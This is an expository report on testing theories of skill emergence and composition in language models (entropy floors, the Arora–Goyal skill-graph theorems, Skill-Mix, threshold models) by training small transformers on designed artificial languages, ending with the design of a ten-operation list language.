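# Testing theories of how language models learn skills by training small transformers on small artificial languages

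## What is being tested, and why researchers build small languages for it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. While training on a very large amount of writing, it learns to match brackets, make verbs agree with their subjects, add numbers and work out what a pronoun refers to, without anyone programming these skills individually. Some skills appear early in training and some late, and some appear only in large networks. Researchers have proposed several theories to explain the order in which skills appear, how much text or how large a network each skill requires, and how a network comes to combine skills it learned separately.

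The theories are hard to check on the models they describe, largely because of the training text. Researchers can record every weight and every loss value during training, which few sciences can match, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. But nobody has a list of the skills that a web corpus calls for, or an index of which sentences call for which skill. Testing a theory that models learn common skills first requires knowing how common each skill is, and researchers can't count the skills in a web corpus without such an index. This is probably one reason why theoretical work on large language models is still young and scattered, as Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Beyond the Black Box*.

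Researchers therefore write their own small languages. A small language is an artificial language that is generated by known rules, involves few skills, and can be used to train a small model from scratch. Understanding why this helps requires knowing how a language model's performance is measured.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In next-token prediction, it uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

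Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position use information from earlier positions, and a small neural network then processes the result. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The small transformers in this research have the same parts, but perhaps two layers instead of dozens.

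The score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of log(1/*q*) over the tokens in the text, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token adds nothing to the total if the model gave it a probability of 1, log 2 (about 0.69 nats) if the probability was one half, and about 6.9 nats if it was one in a thousand.

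No model can bring this average down to zero on ordinary text, because writers have choices. Suppose that after "she poured herself a cup of" half of all writers put "tea" and half put "coffee". The best any model can do is to give each word a probability of one half, and it then pays 0.69 nats every time. This unavoidable cost is the entropy of the text. Write *p*(*w*) for the true probability of the next word *w* and *q*(*w*) for the model's. The expected loss then splits exactly in two:

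Σ *p*(*w*) log(1/*q*(*w*)) = Σ *p*(*w*) log(1/*p*(*w*)) + Σ *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*))

The first term on the right is the entropy floor, the lowest average loss any model can reach. It depends only on the language. The second term is the excess loss, the part due to what the model has not learned. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, so it is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

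Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use an old example to show why the excess is the part of the loss to watch. A model reads "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and is asked who feared violence. Grammar allows either group, but a human reader is certain that it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that assigns each group a probability of one half, as language models of about 2016 did, has a loss of log 2, all of it excess, because it has failed to learn something. The model in the tea or coffee example has the same loss, but none of it is excess, because that model has nothing left to learn.

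The same split explains how a small change in loss can go with a large change in ability. Arora and Goyal use a formula fitted to the Chinchilla models, in which the loss is 1.61 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28, with *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. They read the constant 1.61 as the entropy of the text and the other two terms as excess. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86. Multiplying both by ten lowers the loss by 7 percent, to about 1.73, but halves the excess, from 0.25 to 0.12.

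### Why the floor of natural text stays out of reach

On a real corpus, however, nobody can do this subtraction with any confidence. Arora and Goyal say explicitly that the excess cannot be computed from the corpus alone. A corpus records only the word that came next, not the other words the writer might have used. Distinguishing the councilmen example from the cup of tea example requires asking people. The 1.61 in the formula does not solve this problem, because it comes from extrapolating a fitted curve to infinite size and changes with how the text is split into tokens.

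Direct attempts to find the floor have not found one either. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave four models increasingly long stretches of text and recorded the average loss on what came next. This average is only an upper bound on the entropy. On web text, it was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, whereas Claude Shannon thought his guessing experiments with human subjects suggested a plateau near 100. Only poetry seemed to approach a plateau. The results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero as the context grows. If the floor of English might be anywhere from zero up to the best model's loss, there is little basis for saying how much a model has left to learn.

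In a small language, the floor can be calculated from the rules. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, gives about the simplest example. He paired random eight-character strings so that each string A leads to one string B, while each B has *K* different As leading to it. Predicting B from A has a floor of zero, and predicting A from B has a floor of log *K*, because *K* answers are equally correct. With *K* = 5, a transformer trained from scratch reached a loss of 0.91 nats forwards (A to B) and 3.68 backwards. The floor accounts for 1.61 of the 2.77-nat difference. The other 1.16 is excess, which suggests that the network learned the backward direction less well. However, the subtraction is valid only if the loss and the floor are in the same units. The floor of log *K* is for a whole string, and a loss averaged over the string's tokens would have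 a floor several times lower. Sahasrabudhe leaves tokenisation aside, so his figure of 1.16 is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about transformers.

Researchers can also use a calculated loss floor to tell when a model has finished learning. In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025), the task consists of questions about pairs of bits in a string. When either bit lies beyond the part of the string the model sees, no model can do better than chance, so the floor is log 2 times the share of such questions. At a context length of 17, the floor is 0.4643 nats and the trained network reached 0.4648. At 50, the figures are 0.0612 and 0.0613, so the network had practically nothing left to learn at either length.

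Researchers can calculate more than one such reference line from the rules. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, generate four-token sequences from a random grammar and train a transformer to predict the fourth token. They compute the exact lowest loss a predictor can reach using only the third token, and the exact lowest loss using all three. If the learning curve flattens at the higher of these two values, the network has learned how the fourth token depends on the third but nothing yet from the first two. Researchers can't interpret a flat stretch in the loss curve this way when the training data is web text.

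Researchers can also work out which parts of a grammar the excess comes from. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) proves that the KL divergence for a whole grammar splits into contributions from its sub-grammars, each weighted by its probability, although the simplest version assumes that the model treats a sub-grammar the same way wherever it occurs. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used 20,000 samples to estimate the divergence between a known grammar and trained GPT models. Nobody can do the same for English, because its full grammar is unknown.

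### Setting the frequencies and repeating the run

Researchers who write the rules of an artificial language can also change them. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies both natural and artificial text. On natural text, the researchers could measure when a model learned each token, but only after the fact. They could not easily alter the mixture of easy and hard material that produced those times while keeping the rest of the training fixed. They therefore used artificial arithmetic, with sums and products modulo 23, where the length of an expression sets its difficulty. One training set contained lengths one to ten in equal numbers, and another favoured short expressions, with frequencies close to 1/length². The model, the optimiser and the task stayed the same, so the obvious cause of any difference between the learning curves is the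 change in frequencies. With equal numbers, the overall loss fell almost in a straight line, without the clear power-law curve usual for natural text, and the network learned the short expressions first and the long ones last.

Experiments on small languages also take much less computing. The natural-text part of the same study took more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights, and used 1,178 GPU-days. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's main network has only about 1.6 million weights, so they could repeat each experiment eight times, each with a new random grammar, starting weights and data, and report how much the results varied. Testing a theory that predicts when a skill appears requires this repetition, because in a single run nobody can tell whether the skill is usually learned late or was delayed by an unlucky start.

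Researchers can also leave something out of a small language on purpose, which they cannot do with a web corpus. This matters for claims about combining skills, which need some definitions first.

### Skill, emergence, composition

In this report, a skill is an ability needed to predict some of the text correctly, such as matching brackets or applying "reverse" to a list. Arora and Goyal similarly treat a skill as something a reader must apply to understand certain pieces of text. They define a model's competence at a skill as the share of test questions on those pieces that the model answers correctly. Their theory doesn't need a list of the actual skills, which makes it general but also awkward to test on natural text.

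Emergence is a fast rise in performance on a task as data, model size or training time grows. How fast the rise appears depends partly on how performance is measured. Suppose a task's answer is ten tokens long and, for simplicity, that the model gets each token right independently. If the chance per token rises from 80 to 95 percent, the chance of a wholly correct answer rises from 11 to 60 percent. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore considers two possible explanations for a sudden jump in a benchmark score. The network may have acquired a new internal mechanism, or a smoothly improving ability may have crossed the benchmark's threshold. Both can be true at once. Arora and Goyal hold that improvement is gradual for most tasks, and prefer the term "slow emergence".

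Composition is the use of several skills together in one task. Researchers want to know whether a model can combine skills that it never saw together in training, which is hard to test with natural text. Ten thousand skills give about 4 × 10¹⁴ different sets of four, while a large training corpus of the kind Arora and Goyal consider has about 10¹³ tokens, so most combinations must be missing from it. But without an index of skills, nobody can tell which ones are missing, or whether a particular success was a new combination or a remembered one. In a small language, the researcher can pick a combination, remove every example of it from the training text, check that each of its skills still occurs elsewhere, and test the model on this held-out combination.

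Researchers mostly use three kinds of small language. In a bit puzzle, the model sees a string of zeros and ones and must report a fact about a few of them, such as whether the third, eighth and eleventh contain an odd number of ones. An artificial grammar is a set of rules that repeatedly expand symbols into other symbols until only the tokens the model sees remain, much as a sentence expands into phrases and phrases into words. Simple programs are short series of operations on numbers, lists or a toy world, and the model must predict the result or the next instruction.

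### From a theory to a claim about large models

Every test of this kind starts from a theory, for example that a network learns each skill separately and needs a fixed number of examples of it. This theory predicts that if a skill appears half as often, the network will take twice as long to learn it. To test the prediction, the researcher builds a small language with two equally hard puzzles, one half as frequent as the other, trains a model on it, and measures the training step at which the excess loss on each puzzle has fallen by half. If the rarer puzzle takes twice as long, the researcher may then claim that large models also learn rare skills late for this reason.

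A theory's prediction can depend on an unstated assumption, such as which optimiser is used. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derive, for a simple linear model on grammars with many rules per symbol, a learning time proportional to vocabulary size under Adam, the usual optimiser, but proportional to its square under plain gradient descent. The prediction can also be so loose that no result would count against it, so Simon and colleagues insist on quantitative predictions that an experiment could refute. The small language can lack the feature that matters. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) notes that researchers usually set the frequencies of words and constructions themselves, and that these are hard to match to natural language. Finally, the trained model can fall short of what it could have learned. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based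 language models* (2026), small transformers stayed above the known floor at every optimiser setting tried.

The measurement can depend on an arbitrary choice. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta find that learning time grows as vocabulary size to the power 1.05 if they measure until the loss has made half of its total fall, and to the power 1.45 if they measure until it has made nine tenths. Finally, the claim about large models can fail even if everything before it held. Zhao warns that a clean mechanism for modular addition does not imply an equally clean one for language. Conversely, a theory that fails on a bit puzzle may still be right about the models it was meant for, since Simon and colleagues expect a correct theory of realistic networks to break down in many small, handcrafted settings.

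## Turning a theory into a prediction that can fail

A researcher who writes the training language controls a great deal, and some of that control can spoil a test. Suppose a theory assumes that texts mix skills at random. If the researcher builds a language that mixes skills at random, anything that follows from random mixing alone will come out as predicted, whatever the network does. The result looks like a success for the theory, although no network could have produced a different one. So there is some work to do on paper before training anything:

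1. List everything the theory assumes about the text, the network and the training.
2. Separate the assumptions that the rules of the language will make true from those that depend on the network. The experiment tests only the ones that depend on the network.
3. Choose an observable: something the researcher can measure and the theory makes a claim about, such as the loss at which 80 percent of skills reach a given accuracy.
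4. Work out the curve or exponent the theory leads to, in at least two settings of the language, so that the prediction covers a change as well as a level.
5. Write down which results would count against the theory, allowing for chance differences between seeds (the random starting points of training runs).

Zhao does something similar for deep learning theory in general, recording the mathematical object each theory controls, the assumptions it makes and the phenomena it leaves out. Arora and Goyal's skill-graph theory is a good worked example because the second step removes more of it from the test than one would expect.

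### The skill graph

In this theory, text comes in pieces, each between a paragraph and a few pages long. An unknown process picks *k* skills at random from a large set and turns them into a text piece that a reader needs all *k* skills to understand. The skill graph represents skills and text pieces as dots, with a line from each text piece to every skill it needs.

The sentence about the councilmen illustrates the case for random mixing. It requires pronoun resolution, an understanding of "because" and some knowledge of permits and demonstrations. Other sentences that require pronoun resolution describe quite different scenes and need different knowledge, so the skills that appear alongside it look random. Skills in real text are probably less well mixed, since legal vocabulary and legal reasoning, for example, tend to appear together. Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by dividing the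 corpus into clusters, such as news, science and code, with random mixing inside each.

To test understanding, the theory adds cloze questions to each text piece, which are multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared violence?" The training text contains none of them. The theory assumes that a model's average loss on these questions stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its excess loss on ordinary next-word prediction. Arora and Goyal prove a weaker result. If the excess loss at some point in a text is ε, there is an artificial yes-or-no question about the next word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). For ε = 0.05, that allows an error rate of 32 percent, so the theory relies mostly on the assumption.

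A text piece counts as an error if the model's total loss on its questions is at least 1/2. If the average loss per text piece is δ, at most a fraction 2δ of the text pieces can be errors. We call this fraction θ.

An error on a text piece counts against all *k* skills the piece needs, even if the model went wrong on only one of them. A model's competence on a pair of skills is its success rate on the text pieces that need both. This rule can understate the model's competence, but it means Arora and Goyal don't have to define what it means to combine two skills.

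### How unevenly errors can fall

Suppose θ is 0.1. Every text piece has the same number of lines, so the average skill has errors on 10 percent of its text pieces. But the errors may be spread unevenly, so a model might be reliable at nearly everything and very bad at irony and probability. The training text was a sample from the skill graph, so where the model still fails may depend on the graph in unpredictable ways. Arora and Goyal therefore allow the errors to fall anywhere and look for a guarantee that holds for every possible set of error texts of a given size.

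Counting alone gives a weak one. If the average is 10 percent, at most a fifth of the skills can have errors on more than half of their text pieces. Random mixing improves on this, because an error text that involves a weak skill also involves *k* − 1 random others, which makes it hard to pile all the errors onto a few skills. Theorem 8 puts a number on the improvement. Its condition is

H(θ) + *k*θ [ H(αβ) − αβ log(1/α) − (1 − αβ) log(1/(1 − α)) ] < 0

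If α and β satisfy the condition, then at least a share 1 − α of the skills have errors on at most a share βθ of their text pieces. Here α is the share of skills that the guarantee leaves out, and the error rate on the other skills can be at most β times the average. H(*x*) = *x* log(1/*x*) + (1 − *x*) log(1/(1 − *x*)) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *x*. The condition depends only on θ, *k*, α and β.

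The condition compares two exponents. With *N* text pieces, there are about 2^(H(θ)*N*) ways to choose which of them are errors. For any one choice, the error texts send *k*θ*N* lines to random skills, so a group containing a share α of the skills should receive about a share α of those lines. For the errors to cluster badly, the group has to receive a share αβ instead. The chance of that is about 2 to the power of *k*θ*N* times the square bracket, which is negative. When the two terms sum to less than zero, the chance shrinks faster than the number of choices grows, so for large *N* no choice of error texts clusters that badly. The argument also requires far more text pieces than skills.

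With θ = 0.1, *k* = 8, α = 0.2 and logarithms to base 2, H(0.1) is 0.469 and *k*θ is 0.8. At β = 3.0 the bracket is −0.551 and the sum is +0.028, so the condition fails. At β = 3.1 the bracket is −0.604 and the sum is −0.014, so it holds. The sum crosses zero near β = 3.07, so at least 80 percent of the skills have errors on at most about 31 percent of their text pieces. With *k* = 16, the crossing point falls to about 2.43 and the guarantee improves to 24 percent, because errors can cluster less when text needs more skills at once.

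These figures assume a very good model. The formula for the Chinchilla models gave an excess loss of 0.25 at 70 billion weights. If the cloze loss equals the excess loss per token, θ could be as high as 0.5. For *k* = 8 the same calculation then gives a limit above 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Reaching θ = 0.1 would require an excess loss of 0.05. The excess halves each time model and data both grow tenfold, so this would take more than two such increases.

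### From single skills to pairs

Corollary 13 concerns combinations. If the loss falls by half, the guarantee for pairs of skills becomes the one that single skills had before.

The proof joins text pieces two at a time. Each double piece needs 2*k* random skills, which one can treat as *k* random pairs. The two skills in a pair should come from the same half, since a reader never has to combine skills from different halves. If a share θ/2 of the single pieces are errors, at most a share θ of the double pieces contain one. Theorem 8 then applies with the same *k* and θ, but to pairs instead of skills. In the example with *k* = 8, cutting the error share from 0.1 to 0.05 means that at least 80 percent of pairs have errors on at most 31 percent of their text pieces. The same cut lowers the limit for single skills to about 16 percent.

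Another halving gives the same guarantee for groups of four. Together with the Chinchilla formula, this means that the size of the groups a model can handle doubles each time the model is scaled up tenfold. In Arora and Goyal's example with 10,000 skills, if a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills, one trained on 10 trillion should be good at most groups of eight, even though its training text contains almost none of these groups.

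Their summary goes a little further than the corollary, however, in claiming that competence on pairs rises to at least the earlier level of competence on single skills. The corollary compares guarantees, not actual competence. If competence on single skills is much higher than its guarantee, competence on pairs could lag by more than a factor of two in loss without contradicting any theorem.

### What a network could get wrong

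The theory doesn't model training. It takes the scaling law as an observed fact and leaves out gradient descent, the architecture and the order of the data, which limits what it can explain. Almost every fresh text piece contains some combination of skills that was absent from the training text, so a model with a low loss on fresh text already handles new combinations. The theory takes that low loss from the scaling law and adds an account of how the remaining errors spread over skills and groups of skills. Arora and Goyal are fairly open about this, and describe the scaling law as a powerful bias in how models learn, which they use without explaining.

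We can now apply the second step of the procedure. In a small language, the researcher fixes *k*, mixes the skills at random, gives every question one correct answer and calculates the entropy floor. Theorem 8 and Corollary 13 then hold mathematically. If fewer than 80 percent of the skills stayed under the 31 percent limit, the researcher should look for a bug or a test set too small for the theorem to apply. The researcher would learn nothing about the network by checking the limit.

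The cloze assumption depends on the network and is the easiest part of the theory to refute. The researcher records the excess loss and the cloze loss throughout training, in networks of several sizes. The ratio of the two losses should stay constant to within about 10 percent. If the excess loss halves while the cloze loss barely changes, the assumed link between prediction and understanding does not hold in this language, and the theorems no longer apply to skills there.

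To test the effect of *k*, the researcher has to measure how errors are spread across skills, because the average skill has errors on a share θ of its text pieces whatever *k* is. One suitable measure is the error share that 80 percent of skills stay below, compared across networks with the same θ but trained on languages with different *k*. The theorem only limits this figure to at most 31 percent for *k* = 8 and 24 percent for *k* = 16. Networks whose errors are spread evenly across skills would score close to 10 percent in both languages, which is within the limits even though the larger *k* would have made no practical difference.

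The lag between single skills and pairs can be measured by dividing the loss at which 80 percent of single skills reach some level of competence by the loss at which 80 percent of pairs reach it. On the stronger reading in Arora and Goyal's summary, this ratio should be at most two. A ratio of five, repeated over many seeds, would refute that reading but not the corollary.

The theory also implies that groups containing frequent skills become reliable sooner. The frequency-order theory, in which networks learn skills one at a time from most to least frequent, implies the same.

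### Skill-Mix and its successors

The best-known experiments connected with the theory used large chatbots. For *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) collected 101 skills with Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They gave a model *k* random skills with their definitions and one topic, and it had to show all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. GPT-4 graded the answers, giving one point for each skill and one each for fitting the topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The researchers counted how often the best of three attempts earned full marks.

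| Model (2023) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 22% | 5% | 2% | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

Larger models could generally combine more skills, as the theory implies. A later paper by an overlapping group calls this a validation, which seems too strong because no particular score would have counted against the theory. The theory predicts that the number of skills a model can combine doubles when model and data both grow tenfold, but the LLaMA-2 models all had the same training data. Skill-Mix also measures how well models write text to fit a list of skill definitions, while the theory is about answering questions on text drawn from the same source as the training text.

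The result on frequency is similarly mixed. Yu and colleagues removed the 17 skills that were most common in an open web corpus, which should make the task harder if the theory is right. Under a stricter marking rule that gave no credit for naming a skill outright, GPT-4's score fell from 24 to 12 percent at *k* = 5 but rose slightly at *k* = 2, 3 and 4.

Yu and colleagues also tried to show that GPT-4 was producing combinations it had never seen. With the common skills removed, they estimated that a skill occurs in at most 1.44 percent of sentences and a topic in at most 0.22 percent, in a corpus of at most 50 billion sentences. The expected number of sentences with a given topic and five given skills is at most 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰, or about 0.07, so the corpus can contain at most about 7 percent of the possible combinations. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 percent of combinations,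 so more than a third of those successes must be new. The calculation treats skills as independent, which the researchers checked only for pairs, and it uses an open corpus in place of GPT-4's own training text. With a small language, the researcher could search the training set for each combination instead.

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether smaller models can learn to combine skills from examples. They had GPT-4 write 13,957 short texts, each showing one, two or three skills, and fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on them. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills, while the test asked for combinations of the other skills, such as logic and theory of mind. The single-skill texts covered all 101 skills, so the model had seen each tested skill during fine-tuning, but only on its own.

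| Fine-tuning texts | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| One skill only | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the score for single skills but hardly changed the score for three. Training on combinations of other skills raised the three-skill score a lot. This suggests that combining skills is partly a separate ability, at least for this kind of writing task. Zhao and colleagues say that the result lies outside the skill-graph theory, which covers combinations of skills that occur in the training data. In another of their comparisons, which is closer to the theory, the model learned more from around 8,000 texts, 2,000 of which showed three skills, than from 10,000 texts that showed one or two.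 That fits the claim that models learn skills better from richer text, although the test also required exactly the kind of answer that the richer texts contained.

### A threshold in the number of texts

Liao, Chang and Hong (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, keep the skill graph but replace the scaling law with an explicit learning process. Their simplest learner can learn a new skill from a text only if it already has every other skill the text needs. It therefore learns first from texts that need a single skill, then from texts that need one of those skills and one new one. It goes through the training texts repeatedly until it can learn nothing more. Liao and colleagues borrow the mathematics from engineers, who use the same procedure to recover lost symbols in a transmitted message, filling in a missing symbol wherever all the others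 in a check are known.

Let *R* be the number of training texts divided by the number of skills, and let the number of skills in a text vary at random (a Poisson distribution) around a mean of *c*. Write *u* for the share of skills still unlearned at the end. A text can teach one of its skills if none of its other skills is unlearned, which has probability e^(−*cu*). A skill occurs in *cR* texts on average, and it stays unlearned only if none of them teaches it. This gives

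*u* = exp(−*cR* e^(−*cu*))

The learner fails on a fresh text with probability 1 − e^(−*cu*).

For large *c*, the solution jumps at a threshold value of *R*. With *c* = 5 and *R* = 2.4, the learner ends up with 18 percent of the skills and fails on 98 percent of fresh texts. With *R* = 2.5, it fails on about 2 in 100,000. Liao and colleagues put the threshold at *R* of about 1, 1.5 and 2.5 for *c* = 3, 4 and 5. According to the equation, the jump occurs only if *c* exceeds e (about 2.72), and below that the error falls smoothly. A stronger learner, which can learn two new skills from one text, needs far fewer texts, with thresholds of roughly 0.5 and 0.6 for *c* = 4 and 5.

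Liao and colleagues extend the model to specialised skills that have basic skills as prerequisites. In their example, specialised texts are nearly useless until the number of basic texts passes its own threshold. They checked part of the theory by simulating random graphs with 20,000 nodes, but did not train any language models.

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, point out that the two theories define emergence differently. For Arora and Goyal it is a gradual increase in the size of the skill groups a model handles reliably. For Liao and colleagues it is a sudden change at some ratio of texts to skills, and model size plays no part. Nayak and Varshney include model size by making the number of things a model can learn proportional to its number of weights. They then derive the rule that model and data should grow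 in equal proportion, which the Chinchilla researchers had found by experiment.

Another assumption is that composition is transitive: a model that has seen skill A with B often enough, and B with C, can combine A with C. On this account, skills emerge suddenly when such chains connect most of them, much as in the percolation theory that researchers have tested on artificial grammars. With a small language, researchers can easily test the assumption by removing every text that contains both A and C and checking whether the model can still combine them.

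### The missing test

No published study seems to have trained transformers on a language built as a skill graph and compared the results with either theory. Several come close. *The Role of Task Complexity in Emergent Abilities of Small Language Models* (2025) trains small models on nested list operations and sets the difficulty by combining operations. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* studies composition on artificial tasks. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses a method from *Skill Neologisms* (2026) to teach models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families six new operations on digits, such as replacing each digit *d* by 9 − *d*. Each new skill consists of 20 added input vectors, and the rest of the model stays frozen. A training example can combine a new skill with up to two operations the model already knows, but never with another new skill, so all 30 ordered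 pairs of new skills are certain to be held out. This tests composition cleanly, but the base models were trained on natural text, whose entropy floor is unknown, and the design doesn't mix *k* skills at random in each text.

A direct test could be small. It could use 200 skills, each a simple operation, and texts that each need eight of them. The skills form 19,900 pairs and about 65 million groups of four. A training set of 100,000 texts would contain each pair about 140 times, but only about a tenth of the groups of four. The other groups would be missing by chance. This suits the theory, which covers only fresh texts drawn in the same way as the training texts. Removing chosen combinations would be a harder test for the network, but failing it would not count against Arora and Goyal's theory. A million fresh texts would include each pair about 1,400 times, enough to measure how far pairs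 lag behind single skills.

Varying the number of skills per text is the most informative test, because the two theories predict opposite effects. Arora and Goyal expect richer text to be better for learning skills, provided that the loss falls equally fast on rich and simple text. For the simplest learner of Liao and colleagues, richer text is worse. Going from three skills per text to five raises the number of texts needed by a factor of 2.5, and the number of times each skill has to occur from about 3 to about 12. A real network will need many more examples, so the absolute numbers matter little, but an experiment could clearly show that the predicted direction is wrong, and could also show that the sharp increase doesn't occur.

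Another prediction concerns how learning starts. The simplest learner learns nothing without texts that need exactly one skill, however many other texts it sees. With a mean of five skills per text, only 3.4 percent of texts are of this kind, so the researcher can delete them and train again. If the transformer still learns most of the skills, the simplest learner is the wrong model of how it learns, even if the transformer's learning curve has a sudden drop in the predicted place.

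## Designing the small language

The 200-skill language sketched above is one of many that could test these theories. Every design decision, from the number of skills to the choice of held-out combinations, limits the conclusions the results can support. These decisions are easiest to follow in a language small enough to list in full.

### A language of ten operations

Each string in this language contains a program of three operations, an input list of four digits, and the list that results from carrying out the operations in order.

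| No. | Operation | Effect | 4 1 7 2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reverse | puts the digits in the opposite order | 2 7 1 4 |
| 1 | sort | puts the digits in ascending order | 1 2 4 7 |
| 2 | rotate | moves the first digit to the end | 1 7 2 4 |
| 3 | swap | exchanges the first two digits | 1 4 7 2 |
| 4 | add one | adds 1 to each digit, modulo 10 | 5 2 8 3 |
| 5 | complement | replaces each digit *d* by 9 − *d* | 5 8 2 7 |
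| 6 | triple | multiplies each digit by 3, modulo 10 | 2 3 1 6 |
| 7 | running total | replaces each digit by the sum so far, modulo 10 | 4 5 2 4 |
| 8 | maximum | replaces the first digit by the largest | 7 1 7 2 |
| 9 | overwrite | replaces the last digit by the first | 4 1 7 4 |

For example, *rotate, add one, reverse* turns 4 1 7 2 into 1 7 2 4, then 2 8 3 5, and finally 5 3 8 2. The training string contains only the program, the input and the final list, a total of 11 tokens from a vocabulary of 20.

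There are 10³ = 1,000 programs, and the researcher holds out 200 of them. A simple rule is to add up the numbers of the three operations and hold the program out if the sum ends in 0 or 1. Each operation then still occurs in each position in 80 training programs. Any two operations still occur together in any two positions in eight training programs, so the held-out programs are new only in their combination of all three operations.

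If the 800 training programs and the 10,000 possible inputs are all equally likely, the entropy floor is ln 800 + 4 ln 10, or about 15.9 nats per string. The first two operations add 2.30 nats each, the third adds 2.08 because only eight operations can follow any given pair, and each input digit adds 2.30. The output adds nothing because the program and the input determine it completely. A model that guesses the output at random therefore has an excess loss of 9.2 nats on it.

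A model can lower its loss on the program tokens by learning which third operations never follow a given pair. It then gives every held-out program a probability near zero, even if it could execute the program perfectly. The researcher should therefore record the loss on the output tokens separately. In the test, the researcher supplies the program and the input and scores only the output.

### Which skills, how often and how deep

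With ten skills, a researcher can draw a separate learning curve for each. Testing a theory about large numbers of skills, such as Arora and Goyal's theorem or the sharp threshold of Liao and colleagues, requires more than ten, so the test sketched for those theories used 200.

The skills will rarely be equally hard. *Swap* only copies digits, while *running total* has to add as many as four of them. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) measured differences in difficulty in PCFG SET, a language of ten string operations such as reverse and repeat, by putting each operation in front of the same complicated expressions. The ranking was similar for three kinds of network, except that reversing was difficult for the recurrent and convolutional networks but about as easy as swapping or shifting for the transformer. So a researcher can't determine how hard a skill will be from its definition.

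This matters most in a test of whether networks learn frequent skills first. If *running total* is both rare and hard, we can't tell which property made the network learn it late. One remedy is to reassign the frequencies for each run, so that every operation is sometimes common and sometimes rare. Another is to use interchangeable skills. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* draws its operations from the 10! ways of exchanging ten symbols for one another and the 6! ways of reordering six positions. Two random exchanges of symbols should be about equally hard, but they follow no rule like "add one", so the network has to memorise the replacement for each symbol.

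Equal frequencies suit tests of composition, but power-law frequencies suit theories about the order of learning, so it is hard to use one language for both. If an operation's frequency is proportional to 1/rank², the most common operation fills 65 percent of the places in programs and the tenth fills 0.65 percent. A program that uses the tenth operation three times then appears about once in 3.7 million strings, so a training set of a million strings will probably lack it even if nobody holds it out. The loss floor is still easy to calculate. With nothing held out, the program adds 3.7 nats to it on average, compared with 6.9 when the frequencies are equal.

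Programs of two operations would give only 100 combinations, compared with 100,000 for programs of five. Greater depth leaves more programs to hold out but makes training less predictable. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, on the design of architectures, Allen-Zhu (2025) warns against leaving gaps in difficulty. A model trained on one-step and three-step problems, but no two-step ones, may learn the three-step problems only after very long training, and when it does depends heavily on chance. The ten-operation language has such a gap because it contains no programs of one or two operations. Adding all 110 of them to the training programs, with equal probability, raises the floor only slightly, to 16.0 nats.

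The researcher also has to decide whether the strings should show the list after each operation. Showing it adds eight tokens with a floor of zero, and can determine whether the transformer generalizes to new programs. With intermediate lists, the transformer in *Compositional Capabilities* needed training on at most 100 of 3,125 five-step programs to execute nearly all the others. Without them, it failed on new programs even after training on 2,000. The paper's explanation is that without written steps, a transformer has to perform all the operations in one pass through its layers, each in a later layer than the one before, so it may need copies of the same operation in several layers. Even without written steps, training on 250 of 625 two-step programs was enough when one step changed symbols and the other only reordered them. A theory of composition should specify which of these cases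 it covers.

### Vocabulary and randomness

A small vocabulary makes training fast but memorising easier. The ten-operation language has 10,000 inputs and 8 million possible training strings, so a run on a million strings will include nearly every input many times, in various programs. PCFG SET uses 520 symbols and never repeats a string argument, which makes memorising arguments nearly useless. However, a larger vocabulary slows learning, as Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta found for grammars. It also makes the arithmetic operations much harder, because each symbol needs its own entry in the addition table. For this language it is probably better to keep ten digits and hold out some inputs as well as some programs.

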